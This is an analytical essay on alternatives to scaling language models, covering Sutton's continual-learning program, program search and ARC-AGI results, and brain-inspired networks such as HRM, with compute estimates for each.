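Suppose the robot predicts whether the kettle will boil from two conditions, "switched on" and "power cut". Each has a weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weights whose conditions hold. The robot has learned a weight of 1 for "switched on" and 0 for "power cut", so on an ordinary morning it correctly predicts 1, meaning that the water will boil. One day the power fails and the water stays cold. The right answer was 0, and the robot corrects each weight by the rule

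w_i ← w_i + α_i × (target − prediction) × x_i

where x_i is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and α_i is the weight's step size. If both step sizes are 0.5, the weights become 0.5 and −0.5. The robot now handles power cuts correctly, but on an ordinary morning it predicts 0.5. One unusual day has half erased a fact that had held for years.

If the step sizes had been 0 for "switched on" and 1 for "power cut", the weights would have become 1 and −1, and both predictions would be right. Sutton therefore wants the agent to learn a separate step size for every weight. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) treats these step sizes as the way to control what a network retains and what it forgets. Sutton's 1992 algorithm, IDBD, raises a weight's step size when successive corrections move the weight in the same direction, and lowers it when they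 keep reversing, which suggests noise. Sutton expects most weights in a large network to end up with tiny step sizes, so that a new example changes only the few that ought to change.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which is a problem even when forgetting is acceptable. The main evidence is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a study in *Nature* that Sutton co-wrote.

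The team turned ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network trained to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, by making 250 passes through 1,200 pictures. The same network then went on to another pair. The tasks were equally hard on average, so any decline in accuracy meant that the network had become worse at learning. With the best settings, it reached 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

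In a second experiment, the network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Its earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind a network retrained from scratch at each step. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower.

In the third experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that developers also use on language models. With constant floor friction, the robot's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode.

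Dohare and colleagues found that many of the networks' units had gone silent or become near copies of each other. A new network has random weights and therefore a wide variety of units to build on, but training uses up that variety. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding more. It tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ |w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. Periodically, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest u and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does, then protects the unit from replacement for a while so it has time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates, which removed the loss of plasticity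 entirely. With a slight penalty on large weights as well, the walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps.

It is less clear how much this matters for language models. The networks were small, and the team wrote that a systematic study of language models would cost far too much. On the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights was enough to preserve plasticity for at least 5,000 tasks, and language-model developers routinely use something similar. However, the network that learned 100 kinds of object also had such a penalty and still declined. The team also wrote that the problem may not appear over a small number of tasks, and developers usually put a model through only a few stages of training. The remedy addresses the loss of plasticity, not forgetting, and in the 100-object experiment the team kept showing the network its old pictures so that forgetting would not interfere.

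### Keen Technologies and Oak Lab

The video-game programmer John Carmack founded Keen Technologies in 2022. Sutton joined in 2023, when it was a five-person company (Snyder, 2023). In 2026 Sutton and Javed left to start Oak Lab, because Sutton thinks deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas" (BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

Oak Lab's first research post introduces NetworkIDBD, which adapts the 1992 algorithm to neural networks. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that in the company's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in noisy data, while the standard method also learned the noise. Oak Lab's agent learns from each moment as it happens and then discards it, whereas most deep reinforcement learning stores experience and trains on it repeatedly. Oak Lab says its approach needs orders of magnitude less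 compute and energy.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" by combining learned step sizes with a steady supply of new units. He hopes to show this within a couple of years. Javed warned that results will get worse before they get better, and he thinks the big laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that.

### Can the agent start from a language model?

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this question to Sutton. Patel agreed that AI must learn on the job and that most future compute would go into learning from experience. But he thought a language model was the natural starting point, because it already gets some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to strengthen. Sutton disagreed for several reasons.

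Sutton said that a language model has no goal, and that without one there is no right or wrong thing to say. He argued that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so a system with no standard of truth can't have any. This may be fair to a base model, but the objection no longer applies when a developer adds a reward. Sutton told Patel that once reward defines the right action, people can supply prior knowledge and the agent can check it. Reinforcement learning on a language model does this. Whether the model had a goal during pretraining doesn't affect how useful its weights are afterward.

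Sutton also said that language models predict what people would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen." Patel replied that predicting trillions of words requires a model of the world those words describe, and pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is an exception because its consequences can be calculated, while facts about the physical world have to be learned. That exception covers the proofs of October 2026 but not GPT-6 Astra's two days of managing training runs, because nobody can calculate in advance how a training run will turn out.

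Sutton's point about surprise was more persuasive, because a language model's weights don't change when events contradict its prediction. Patel pointed out that a model can notice a mistake partway through a problem and try another approach. That works only while the mistake is still in the context, the text the model can currently draw on, and the next conversation starts without it. Sutton argued that the world is so large that agents need to learn on the job, since no training set could include a particular client's preferences.

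Sutton and Patel then disagreed about how much people learn by imitation. Sutton said that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and that if we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Arctic seal hunting, which involves so many steps that no one could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted the account but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. Even if he is right about its size, people who want AI to do science need that addition, because squirrels have learned by trial and error for millions of years without producing any science.

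Sutton's last argument was historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that AI methods built on human knowledge repeatedly lost to general methods that used more computation. He conceded to Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then scale up, but said that in practice they get locked into the human-knowledge approach. AlphaGo Zero fits the essay's pattern, but AlphaStar does not, since it was far weaker without human games. The lesson is also about researchers' habits, so it is stronger as a reason to fund rival approaches than as evidence that a pretrained network would learn badly.

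By 2026 the two sides were closer. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, and that he objects to stopping the learning afterward. He would still train a new foundation model from scratch, because Oak Lab's algorithms learn step sizes along with knowledge, and existing models have no such step sizes. He cited no experiment showing that step sizes can't be learned later by training an existing model a little longer.

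Even if Javed is right, developers would lose only their trained weights and would keep their text and chips. If learning a step size for every weight doubled the compute needed to train a model of a given size, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would make up the difference in about five months.

### Adding continual learning to language models

Developers already have partial substitutes for continual learning. They can mix old data into new training, or freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights beside it, a method called LoRA. A model can also look things up in a database or keep notes in its context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. It also quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects further scaling to produce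 something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

The coding company Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model with data from its users. Javed accepts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient. Cursor needs a large batch of examples from many people to avoid damaging what the model has already learned, so one user can't teach it something specific.

Developers freeze a model's weights partly by choice. Transformer points out that malicious users could teach a model racism if every conversation changed it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that safety tests done before release may no longer apply once the model changes. An agent built on Sutton's plan would have the same problems.

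In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) try to change the model itself. They observe that a transformer adapts at two extreme speeds. Its attention layers respond to every new token, while its feedforward layers, which hold much of its long-term knowledge, never change after training. Their design, Hope, replaces each feedforward layer with a chain of feedforward layers that update at different rates. One might update every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. The fast layers adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones keep knowledge for longer.

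Some versions of Hope were built from existing models. The feedforward layers of Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were copied into Hope's chains of layers, and the resulting models were trained on 15 billion more tokens. In one test, the models had to sort short texts into a growing list of up to 150 categories. Hope was more accurate than two established continual-learning methods and than a Llama model given the same extra training without the new layers.

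Another test had the models learn two languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. The ordinary model could learn either language from material in its context, but its performance fell sharply when it had to learn one after the other. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's performance on each language alone.

By the usual rule, converting Llama 3 8B to Hope with 15 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting Hope's internal updates. Pretraining Llama 3 8B took about a thousand times as much. Behrouz and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Hope from random weights on 100 billion tokens, using almost the same compute as the conversion. It averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 53.4% for a transformer of the same size. The architecture therefore works without pretrained weights, but starting from them, the same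 compute yields a model six times as large that has already been trained on 15 trillion tokens.

In its full form, Hope replaces attention with a memory that compresses what it has read and loses details. When small models trained from scratch had to find one of several facts hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, Hope succeeded 14.8% of the time and a transformer 61.4%. A version of Hope that kept attention scored 60.8%. For now, the practical design seems to be a transformer with some layers that keep learning.

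Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". People still prepare the data and choose what the model learns, whereas a truly continual learner would have to find its own problems and collect its own examples. Behrouz was also doubtful when an investor asked whether the method would be enough. The tests didn't cover learning a new skill in a real workplace over months, which Patel and Sutton both asked for. But Liu's list of unsolved problems applies at least as much to an agent that starts from nothing. If someone solves them for an agent built on a pretrained model, that agent will learn on the job, and developers will still benefit from all the compute they put into pretraining.

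### How much compute one life would take

An agent that learns only from its own life in the real world can't speed that life up. Suppose it takes 10 steps a second, day and night, for a year. That is about 3.2 × 10^8 steps. If it has a billion parameters and updates all of them once per step, at six operations each, the total is

3.2 × 10^8 × 6 × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP

A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that much arithmetic in about 80 minutes, but the agent would still need a year to gather the experience. This assumes that the agent learns from each moment once and does no planning. The table varies those assumptions. When the agent plans, it imagines 1,600 outcomes per step, the number AlphaGo Zero explored before each move. Each imagined outcome takes two operations per parameter.

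| Agent | Length of life | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1 year | 1.9 × 10^18 |
| 1 billion parameters | 20 years | 3.8 × 10^19 |
| 1 billion parameters, with planning | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 20 years | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| 1 trillion parameters, with planning | 20 years | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| A million copies with 1 billion parameters | 1 year each | 1.9 × 10^24 |
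| A million copies with 1 trillion parameters | 1 year each | 1.9 × 10^27 |

Even a trillion-parameter agent that planned heavily for 20 years would use no more compute than GPT-4's training did. Sutton's approach would therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for a single agent, provided that the agent can learn enough from one lifetime of experience.

Present methods need far more experience than that. AlphaGo Zero played about 5.8 billion moves to learn one board game, which would take 18 years at 10 moves a second. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, or 114 years. An agent reading 10 tokens a second for 20 years would get through 6.3 billion tokens, about 1/2,500 of what Llama 3.1 405B trained on. Sutton would say that better algorithms will learn more from each moment, and children show that this is possible. But his team's walking robot ran for only 50 million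 steps, less than two months at 10 steps a second, so even the claim that learning can continue for years is untested.

Oak Lab's goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Updating every weight 10 times a second takes 6 × 10^13 operations a second, for which an H100 would use roughly 100 watts. Memory is a bigger obstacle. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights fill 2 terabytes, as much as 25 H100s can hold. Javed agrees that the goal is impossible with current technology and that storage alone would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks the goal could become possible in five to ten years.

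### Pooling what copies learn

A developer could get around the limit on time by running many copies of the agent and combining what they learn. Sutton told Patel that copying a trained agent, instead of raising each one from infancy, would be a huge saving and matter much more than learning from people. A million copies could collect a million years of experience in one year. But if each copy had a trillion parameters, together they would use about twice as much compute as the largest language-model run so far, so the approach would no longer save compute.

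Nobody yet knows how to merge the copies' knowledge well. The simplest way is to keep the copies identical by averaging their corrections at every step, but even a copy with only a billion parameters would have to send about 2 gigabytes ten times a second. Each copy would also lose what it had learned about its own household. Javed makes the same complaint about Cursor. If the copies learn separately and merge later, their weights may have drifted too far apart to combine. Sutton raised this problem himself, and added that an agent that absorbs knowledge from outside could be corrupted by it, the way a virus corrupts a computer.

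The ability to copy weights also weakens the case for training agents from scratch. Sutton expects future robots to start with the weights of earlier ones, so he accepts that an agent can inherit most of what it knows. The first agent would have no earlier agent to copy, but starting with the weights of a pretrained language model could spare it more years of experience than starting with any others.

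## Program search

Program search stores what a system learns in short programs, whereas Sutton's agent would store it in the weights of a neural network, as a language model does. Given a few examples of inputs and the right outputs, the system looks for a program that turns each input into its output. Turing Post traces the idea to Alan Turing in the 1940s and says Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill popularized one form of it. When a user retypes two or three names in a new format, Excel finds the rule and fills in the rest of the column.

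Its best-known advocate today is François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for neural networks. Chollet left Google after ten years and founded the laboratory Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* reported in January 2025 that the two planned to combine program search with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Whether such a system would reset the compute needed for advanced AI depends on what guides its search, and the strongest guides so far have been pretrained language models.

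### A small puzzle

Suppose the system gets two examples:

[3, 1, 2] → [6, 4, 2]

[5, 4] → [10, 8]

The search can build programs from five primitives, or basic operations: sort the list (smallest first), reverse it, double every number, add one to every number, and drop the first number. It tries the shortest programs first and runs each one on both inputs.

| Candidate program | Result for [3, 1, 2] | Result for [5, 4] | Passes? |
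|---|---|---|---|
| double | [6, 2, 4] | [10, 8] | no |
| sort, double | [2, 4, 6] | [8, 10] | no |
| reverse, double | [4, 2, 6] | [8, 10] | no |
| sort, reverse, double | [6, 4, 2] | [10, 8] | yes |

There are only 155 programs of up to three steps, so a computer finds the answer at once. Two examples were enough, whereas a neural network trained from scratch would need thousands.

A program that simply stored the two answers would also pass, and it would be useless on a third list. Researchers therefore usually look for the shortest explanation of the data, a rule they call the minimum description length principle:

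total length = bits to write the program + bits to write whatever it fails to explain

Picking one of five primitives takes about 2.3 bits, so the three-step program takes about 7 bits. Storing the five numbers in the answers takes 20 bits, at four bits each. The system ranks the three-step program higher because it is shorter.

### How fast the search grows

With b choices at each step, there are b^d programs of d steps. A useful language might have 50 primitives, and many tasks need programs of ten steps or more.

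| Steps in the program | 50 choices per step | 5 choices per step | 2 choices per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^17 | 10^7 | 10^3 |
| 20 | 10^34 | 10^14 | 10^6 |
| 30 | 10^51 | 10^21 | 10^9 |

A computer that checked a million programs a second would take about 3,000 years to check all 10^17 ten-step programs. If a guide narrowed each step to the five most plausible primitives, the search would take ten seconds.

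The guide has to include the correct primitive among its five choices at every step, though. If it does so 95% of the time, it gets through all ten steps in 60% of cases. At 80% per step, that falls to 11%.

Larger building blocks also shrink the search. If five of the ten steps form a routine that the system has encountered before, it can store that routine as a 51st primitive. The program then has only six steps, and there are about 2 × 10^10 programs of that length, five million times fewer than before.

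### DreamCoder

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere published in 2021, learns both a guide and a library of building blocks, with no language model. It repeats three stages:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, starting with those that a small neural network rates most likely.
2. It compares the solutions, rewrites them to expose the parts they share, and adds a shared part to its library if that makes the library and the solutions shorter overall.
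3. It trains the network on its own solutions. It also writes random programs from the library and runs them, which gives the network as many practice problems as it needs, with the answers known.

Each stage makes the others easier. A better library shortens the programs, so the search solves more tasks, and the network then has more solutions to learn from.

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on eight kinds of task, including drawing, building towers of blocks and editing text. On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, it solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterward. In another test, they gave it 20 simple tasks and a few basic instructions from Lisp, a programming language of the late 1950s. It solved all 20 and rediscovered standard tools of modern programming, such as a function that applies an operation to every item in a list.

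The Lisp experiment took about five days on 64 processors. At 10^10 operations per second per processor, that is about 3 × 10^17 operations, roughly a seventh of what LeWorldModel used to learn to push a block.

DreamCoder trains its network from random weights, so it is a reset in the strict sense, and it uses very little compute. But people chose the tasks and supplied suitable primitives for every domain. Nobody has shown that the same loop could start with a few instructions and grow into a system that reads a contract or runs a laboratory.

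### Chollet and Knoop's argument

In 2019, Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that children pick up, such as counting and simple geometry. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

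For years, brute-force program search did better on ARC-AGI than language models such as GPT-3, which scored zero. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, report that the winner of the 2020 contest scored 19% by searching through programs without any learning, and that an ensemble of such searches reached nearly 50%.

They explain this by comparing a language model to a database of memorized programs. A prompt retrieves a program, and the model can blend it with others, but it can't build a really new one. Their example is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models of the time could decode shifts that are common online but failed on unusual ones, though a system that had learned the rule would handle any shift.

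Chollet blames gradient descent, the method by which networks learn. It makes many small adjustments, which suits judgments that vary smoothly, such as how much a picture looks like a cat. A program is made of separate operations, and nothing lies halfway between "sort" and "reverse", so gradient descent has no slope to follow. In Chollet's view, a transformer trained this way learns an approximation that works on inputs similar to its training examples and can't reliably add numbers.

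Neural networks and program search have opposite strengths. Program search needs very few examples, but it has to test too many candidate programs. Chollet therefore wants to combine the two, and compares the result to a chess player who uses intuition to pick a few promising moves and then calculates where each one leads. A network could turn raw input into objects for the search to work on, or suggest which programs to try.

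Search does need a guide, as the branching calculation shows. The claim about gradient descent is weaker. It explains why a network makes mistakes when it answers directly, but a model can write a program instead. Three lines of code can decode a Caesar cipher for any shift, and a language model that writes and runs them doesn't need its weights to encode the rule exactly.

### Language models as the guide

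By then, researchers were already using language models this way. For ARC-AGI-1, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and kept those that passed. This scored 43%, while GPT-4o scored 5% on a different set of puzzles when it answered directly. Each doubling of the number of programs raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount. Knoop estimated that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, and regarded that as brute force, not intelligence.

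Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, searches more efficiently. It starts with a weak program for a mathematical problem and asks a language model to improve on some of the best versions found so far. It then runs and scores the new program, keeps it if it scores well, and repeats this about a million times. Because each program gets a score instead of a pass or fail, the search can build on partial progress. On the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points of a grid as possible with no three in a line, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating mathematicians' record of 496.

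AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, uses Google's Gemini models to edit whole files of code and needs only thousands of attempts. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. Later that year, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its ShinkaEvolve had found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after about 150 attempts.

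Some systems also improve the guide as they go. SOAR trains a language model further on the record of its own searches. This resembles DreamCoder's third stage, except that SOAR's guide can already write programs when it starts. SOAR took second place in the paper competition of the 2025 ARC Prize, the contest that Knoop and Chollet run, and ARC Prize reports that it solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1.

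Language models can also write world models as programs. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a system called Schema that does this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come with no instructions. Schema has a language model write a program that imitates the game, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and correct the program wherever they differ. The model then uses the program to plan its moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without Schema and 95% with it, although the team used more reasoning to rerun games that had gone badly and kept the better score. The weights were the same in both cases, so Schema made better use of an ability the language model already had.

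All these systems depend on the compute used to train their language model. The size of the model behind FunSearch isn't public, but DeepMind also tried FunSearch with StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. Writing a million 200-token programs with StarCoder would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Training StarCoder took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 15,000 times as much.

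### Weakening or removing the language model

Experiments with weaker models gave conflicting results. DeepMind found that FunSearch didn't depend much on which model it used, provided the model had trained on enough code, and that larger models brought no benefit. AlphaEvolve, however, did worse on both problems tested when it could use only a small model. FunSearch wrote functions of 10 to 20 lines, for which a million suggestions from a small model may be enough. AlphaEvolve rewrote programs hundreds of lines long with far fewer attempts, so each suggestion mattered more.

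Results on ARC-AGI-3 are further evidence that a modest model can do well if it writes programs. Tufa Labs led the contest for open systems in mid-2026 with what ARC Prize describes as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa later won with 72.56%.

Case and Danger ran a more severe test by removing the language model altogether. Their system AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), has no neural network. It evolves programs that compress the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the 2019 test, it scored 13.33% with 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Those 30 seconds amount to about 3 × 10^11 operations, fewer than a language model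 with 100 billion parameters uses to write two tokens.

The 2025 contest winner, a purely neural system, scored 24% on private puzzles at 20 cents each. When Case and Danger combined it with AlexNot, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The two scores come from different puzzle sets, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but hand-built search evidently solves some puzzles that the network misses.

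CompressARC removes the training data but keeps a network, which starts from random weights and learns from a single puzzle by compressing it. It solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. (Small recurrent networks trained from scratch on puzzles have done better.)

These results show that solving such puzzles doesn't require a huge pretrained model. They don't show that AlexNot's approach would extend to other work, because puzzles made of colored squares require little knowledge, most of which people can write down. AlexNot also isn't entirely independent of language models. It doesn't use their weights, but Case and Danger say that Anthropic's Claude models helped with the code and the research.

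### The scores of frontier models

Two months after Knoop and Chollet's 2024 talk, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. This was the first sign that language models could handle unfamiliar puzzles. Chollet called it a surprising step and said, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (reproduced in Willison, 2024).

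ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for AI models only a little longer. Each of its puzzles had been solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The best commercial model scored 37.6% in December 2025, and GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% by July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, tests whether a system can learn by acting. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored squares and a list of allowed actions, and must discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are new to the game, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. The best score at launch was 0.51%.

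The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-run scores that Faisal and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* report.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
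| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In a standard run, the model can carry only its own written notes from one move to the next. An adapted run uses the memory features the developer built for the model, which keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and a human player also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The Next Web therefore went too far when it responded to the gap between the two scores with the headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (a harness is the software around a model). The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapted score is better for judging what a product can do.

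GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in an adapted run. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

### What remains of Chollet's argument

In 2024 Chollet said that language models could not adapt "to the slightest amount of novelty", and that this was a limit of all deep learning. That is now false of pretrained models trained further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI may well have trained its models on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, as it trained o3 on the public ones from ARC-AGI-1. But the private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ substantially from the public ones, and each takes some exploring to understand.

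A better defense is that the models succeeded by doing what Chollet recommended. In standard runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a compact code of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. When it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving guards, and a script that checked its predictions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds this "extraordinarily vindicating" after arguing for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models.

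The notes support the view that symbols are useful for planning. They are much weaker support for a new kind of machine, because a pretrained network produced them without needing a separate search engine or a supplied language of primitives. The best scores also came from adapted runs, where part of the reasoning is hidden, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was symbolic.

Chollet has responded to the scores mainly by limiting what he says they prove. In a March 2026 interview summarized in Summify's *François Chollet*, he attributed the high scores on ARC-AGI-2 to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which can make a model more useful without making it better at handling unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's September analysis of GPT-6 Astra, which Chollet and Knoop both reviewed, calls the result meaningful progress toward generalization. It does not call the model AGI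 (artificial general intelligence), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, before this result, that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. That leaves Chollet with a narrower claim than he made in 2024, and the mathematics results of October 2026 already cast doubt on it.

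### Symbolic descent

Ndea's aim has become more radical. In April 2026 it quoted Chollet as saying that it was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself" called symbolic descent. According to Summify, Ndea wants to replace the neural network with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, and gradient descent with a method that can find such models. Chollet expects these models to need much less data, cost less to run and generalize better, but he puts the chance of success at about 10% to 15%.

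Neither account explains how symbolic descent decides what to change next, which is the hard part. In the puzzle with the two lists, "double" gets one example right. "Sort, double" is closer to the solution, with only one step missing, but gets neither right. A method that accepted only improvements would stop at "double".

Deep learning probably still has a role in the search. In February, Ndea advertised a "Search Guidance" job for someone with experience in reinforcement learning and deep learning, and the company's profile still describes its work as deep learning-guided program synthesis. The new phrase seems to describe the models Ndea wants to produce more than the method for finding them. The approach is a reset if Ndea trains its guide from random weights on the system's own solutions, as DreamCoder does. If the guide is a language model, the approach still depends on the compute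 used to train that model.

Chollet also thinks that the core of an AGI could be fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge. Even if he is right, the length of the code is a poor guide to the compute needed. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT trains a language model with about 600 lines of code, and those same lines could in principle use 10^20 FLOP or 10^25. The compute needed for Chollet's AGI would depend on how much work it takes to fill the store of knowledge.

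Suppose that checking one candidate program takes 10,000 operations and that the system needs a program of 30 steps. If the guide leaves two plausible choices per step, the search takes about 10^13 operations, which a laptop can do in minutes. If it leaves five, finding that single program takes about 10^25 operations, or half of what GPT-4's training used. A forecaster who expects symbolic descent to succeed should therefore allow for a compute requirement far below or far above that of language models, depending almost entirely on how good the guide is.

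A search without a language model would also use existing hardware less efficiently. GPUs are fast when thousands of their units perform the same operation on different numbers, but a program search runs thousands of different programs that branch in different ways. DreamCoder's search and AlexNot both ran on ordinary processors. Data centers have plenty of ordinary processors, but most of the money spent on AI computing has gone into GPUs, which would be useful mainly for running the guide.

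## Brain-inspired networks built so far

Other researchers keep neural networks but model their design on the brain. People can learn a new kind of puzzle from a few examples, and their brains use very little power, so a network that copied the right features might need much less data and compute. Researchers have built several such networks, some starting from random weights, as a reset in the strict sense requires, and others from the weights of a language model.

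### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-known brain-inspired network comes from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. William Chen, one of its founders, told Fortune (2025) that they turned down an offer from Elon Musk's xAI because they wanted an architecture without the structural limits of language models.

The limit that concerns them is depth. A transformer puts each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many steps in a row before it has to output something. Language models get around this by writing out their reasoning and reading it back. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, call that a crutch, because one wrong step can derail everything after it. Their network, HRM, repeatedly updates its internal states without writing anything. It has a fast module and a slow one, modeled on the way slower areas of the brain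 guide faster ones:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle, z_L is the fast module's state and z_H is the slow module's. On a Sudoku, the loop goes like this:

1. HRM converts the 81 squares into embeddings, x.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, while the slow module's state stays fixed.
3. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
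4. Steps 2 and 3 happen again, and HRM reads a filled-in grid off the slow module's state.
5. In training, an algorithm compares the grid with the solution and adjusts the weights. HRM then starts another round from the states it has reached, for up to 16 rounds.

Each update passes through four layers, so 16 rounds amount to 384 layers of computation, though the network has only eight layers. Both modules are ordinary transformer blocks trained by gradient descent, and only their arrangement imitates the brain.

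HRM has 27 million parameters and starts from random weights. It scored 40.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, while o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time, scored 34.5%. Frontier models have since passed 98%. HRM also solved 74.5% of the large mazes and 55% of the very hard Sudokus it was tested on. Leading language models scored zero on both. HRM had only about 1,000 training examples for each kind of puzzle, though the team made more ARC and Sudoku examples by rotating, recoloring or shuffling the originals. The near-perfect Sudoku accuracy highlighted in the paper came from training on 3.8 million puzzles.

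### Was it the hierarchy?

According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model, then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced it.

The brain-like hierarchy contributed little to HRM's score. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM, without tuning and with less compute. The repeated rounds mattered much more. Allowing a second round raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds did over 15 points better even when tested with only one.

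Sapient's main evidence for the analogy with the brain is a measurement called the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's state varies:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

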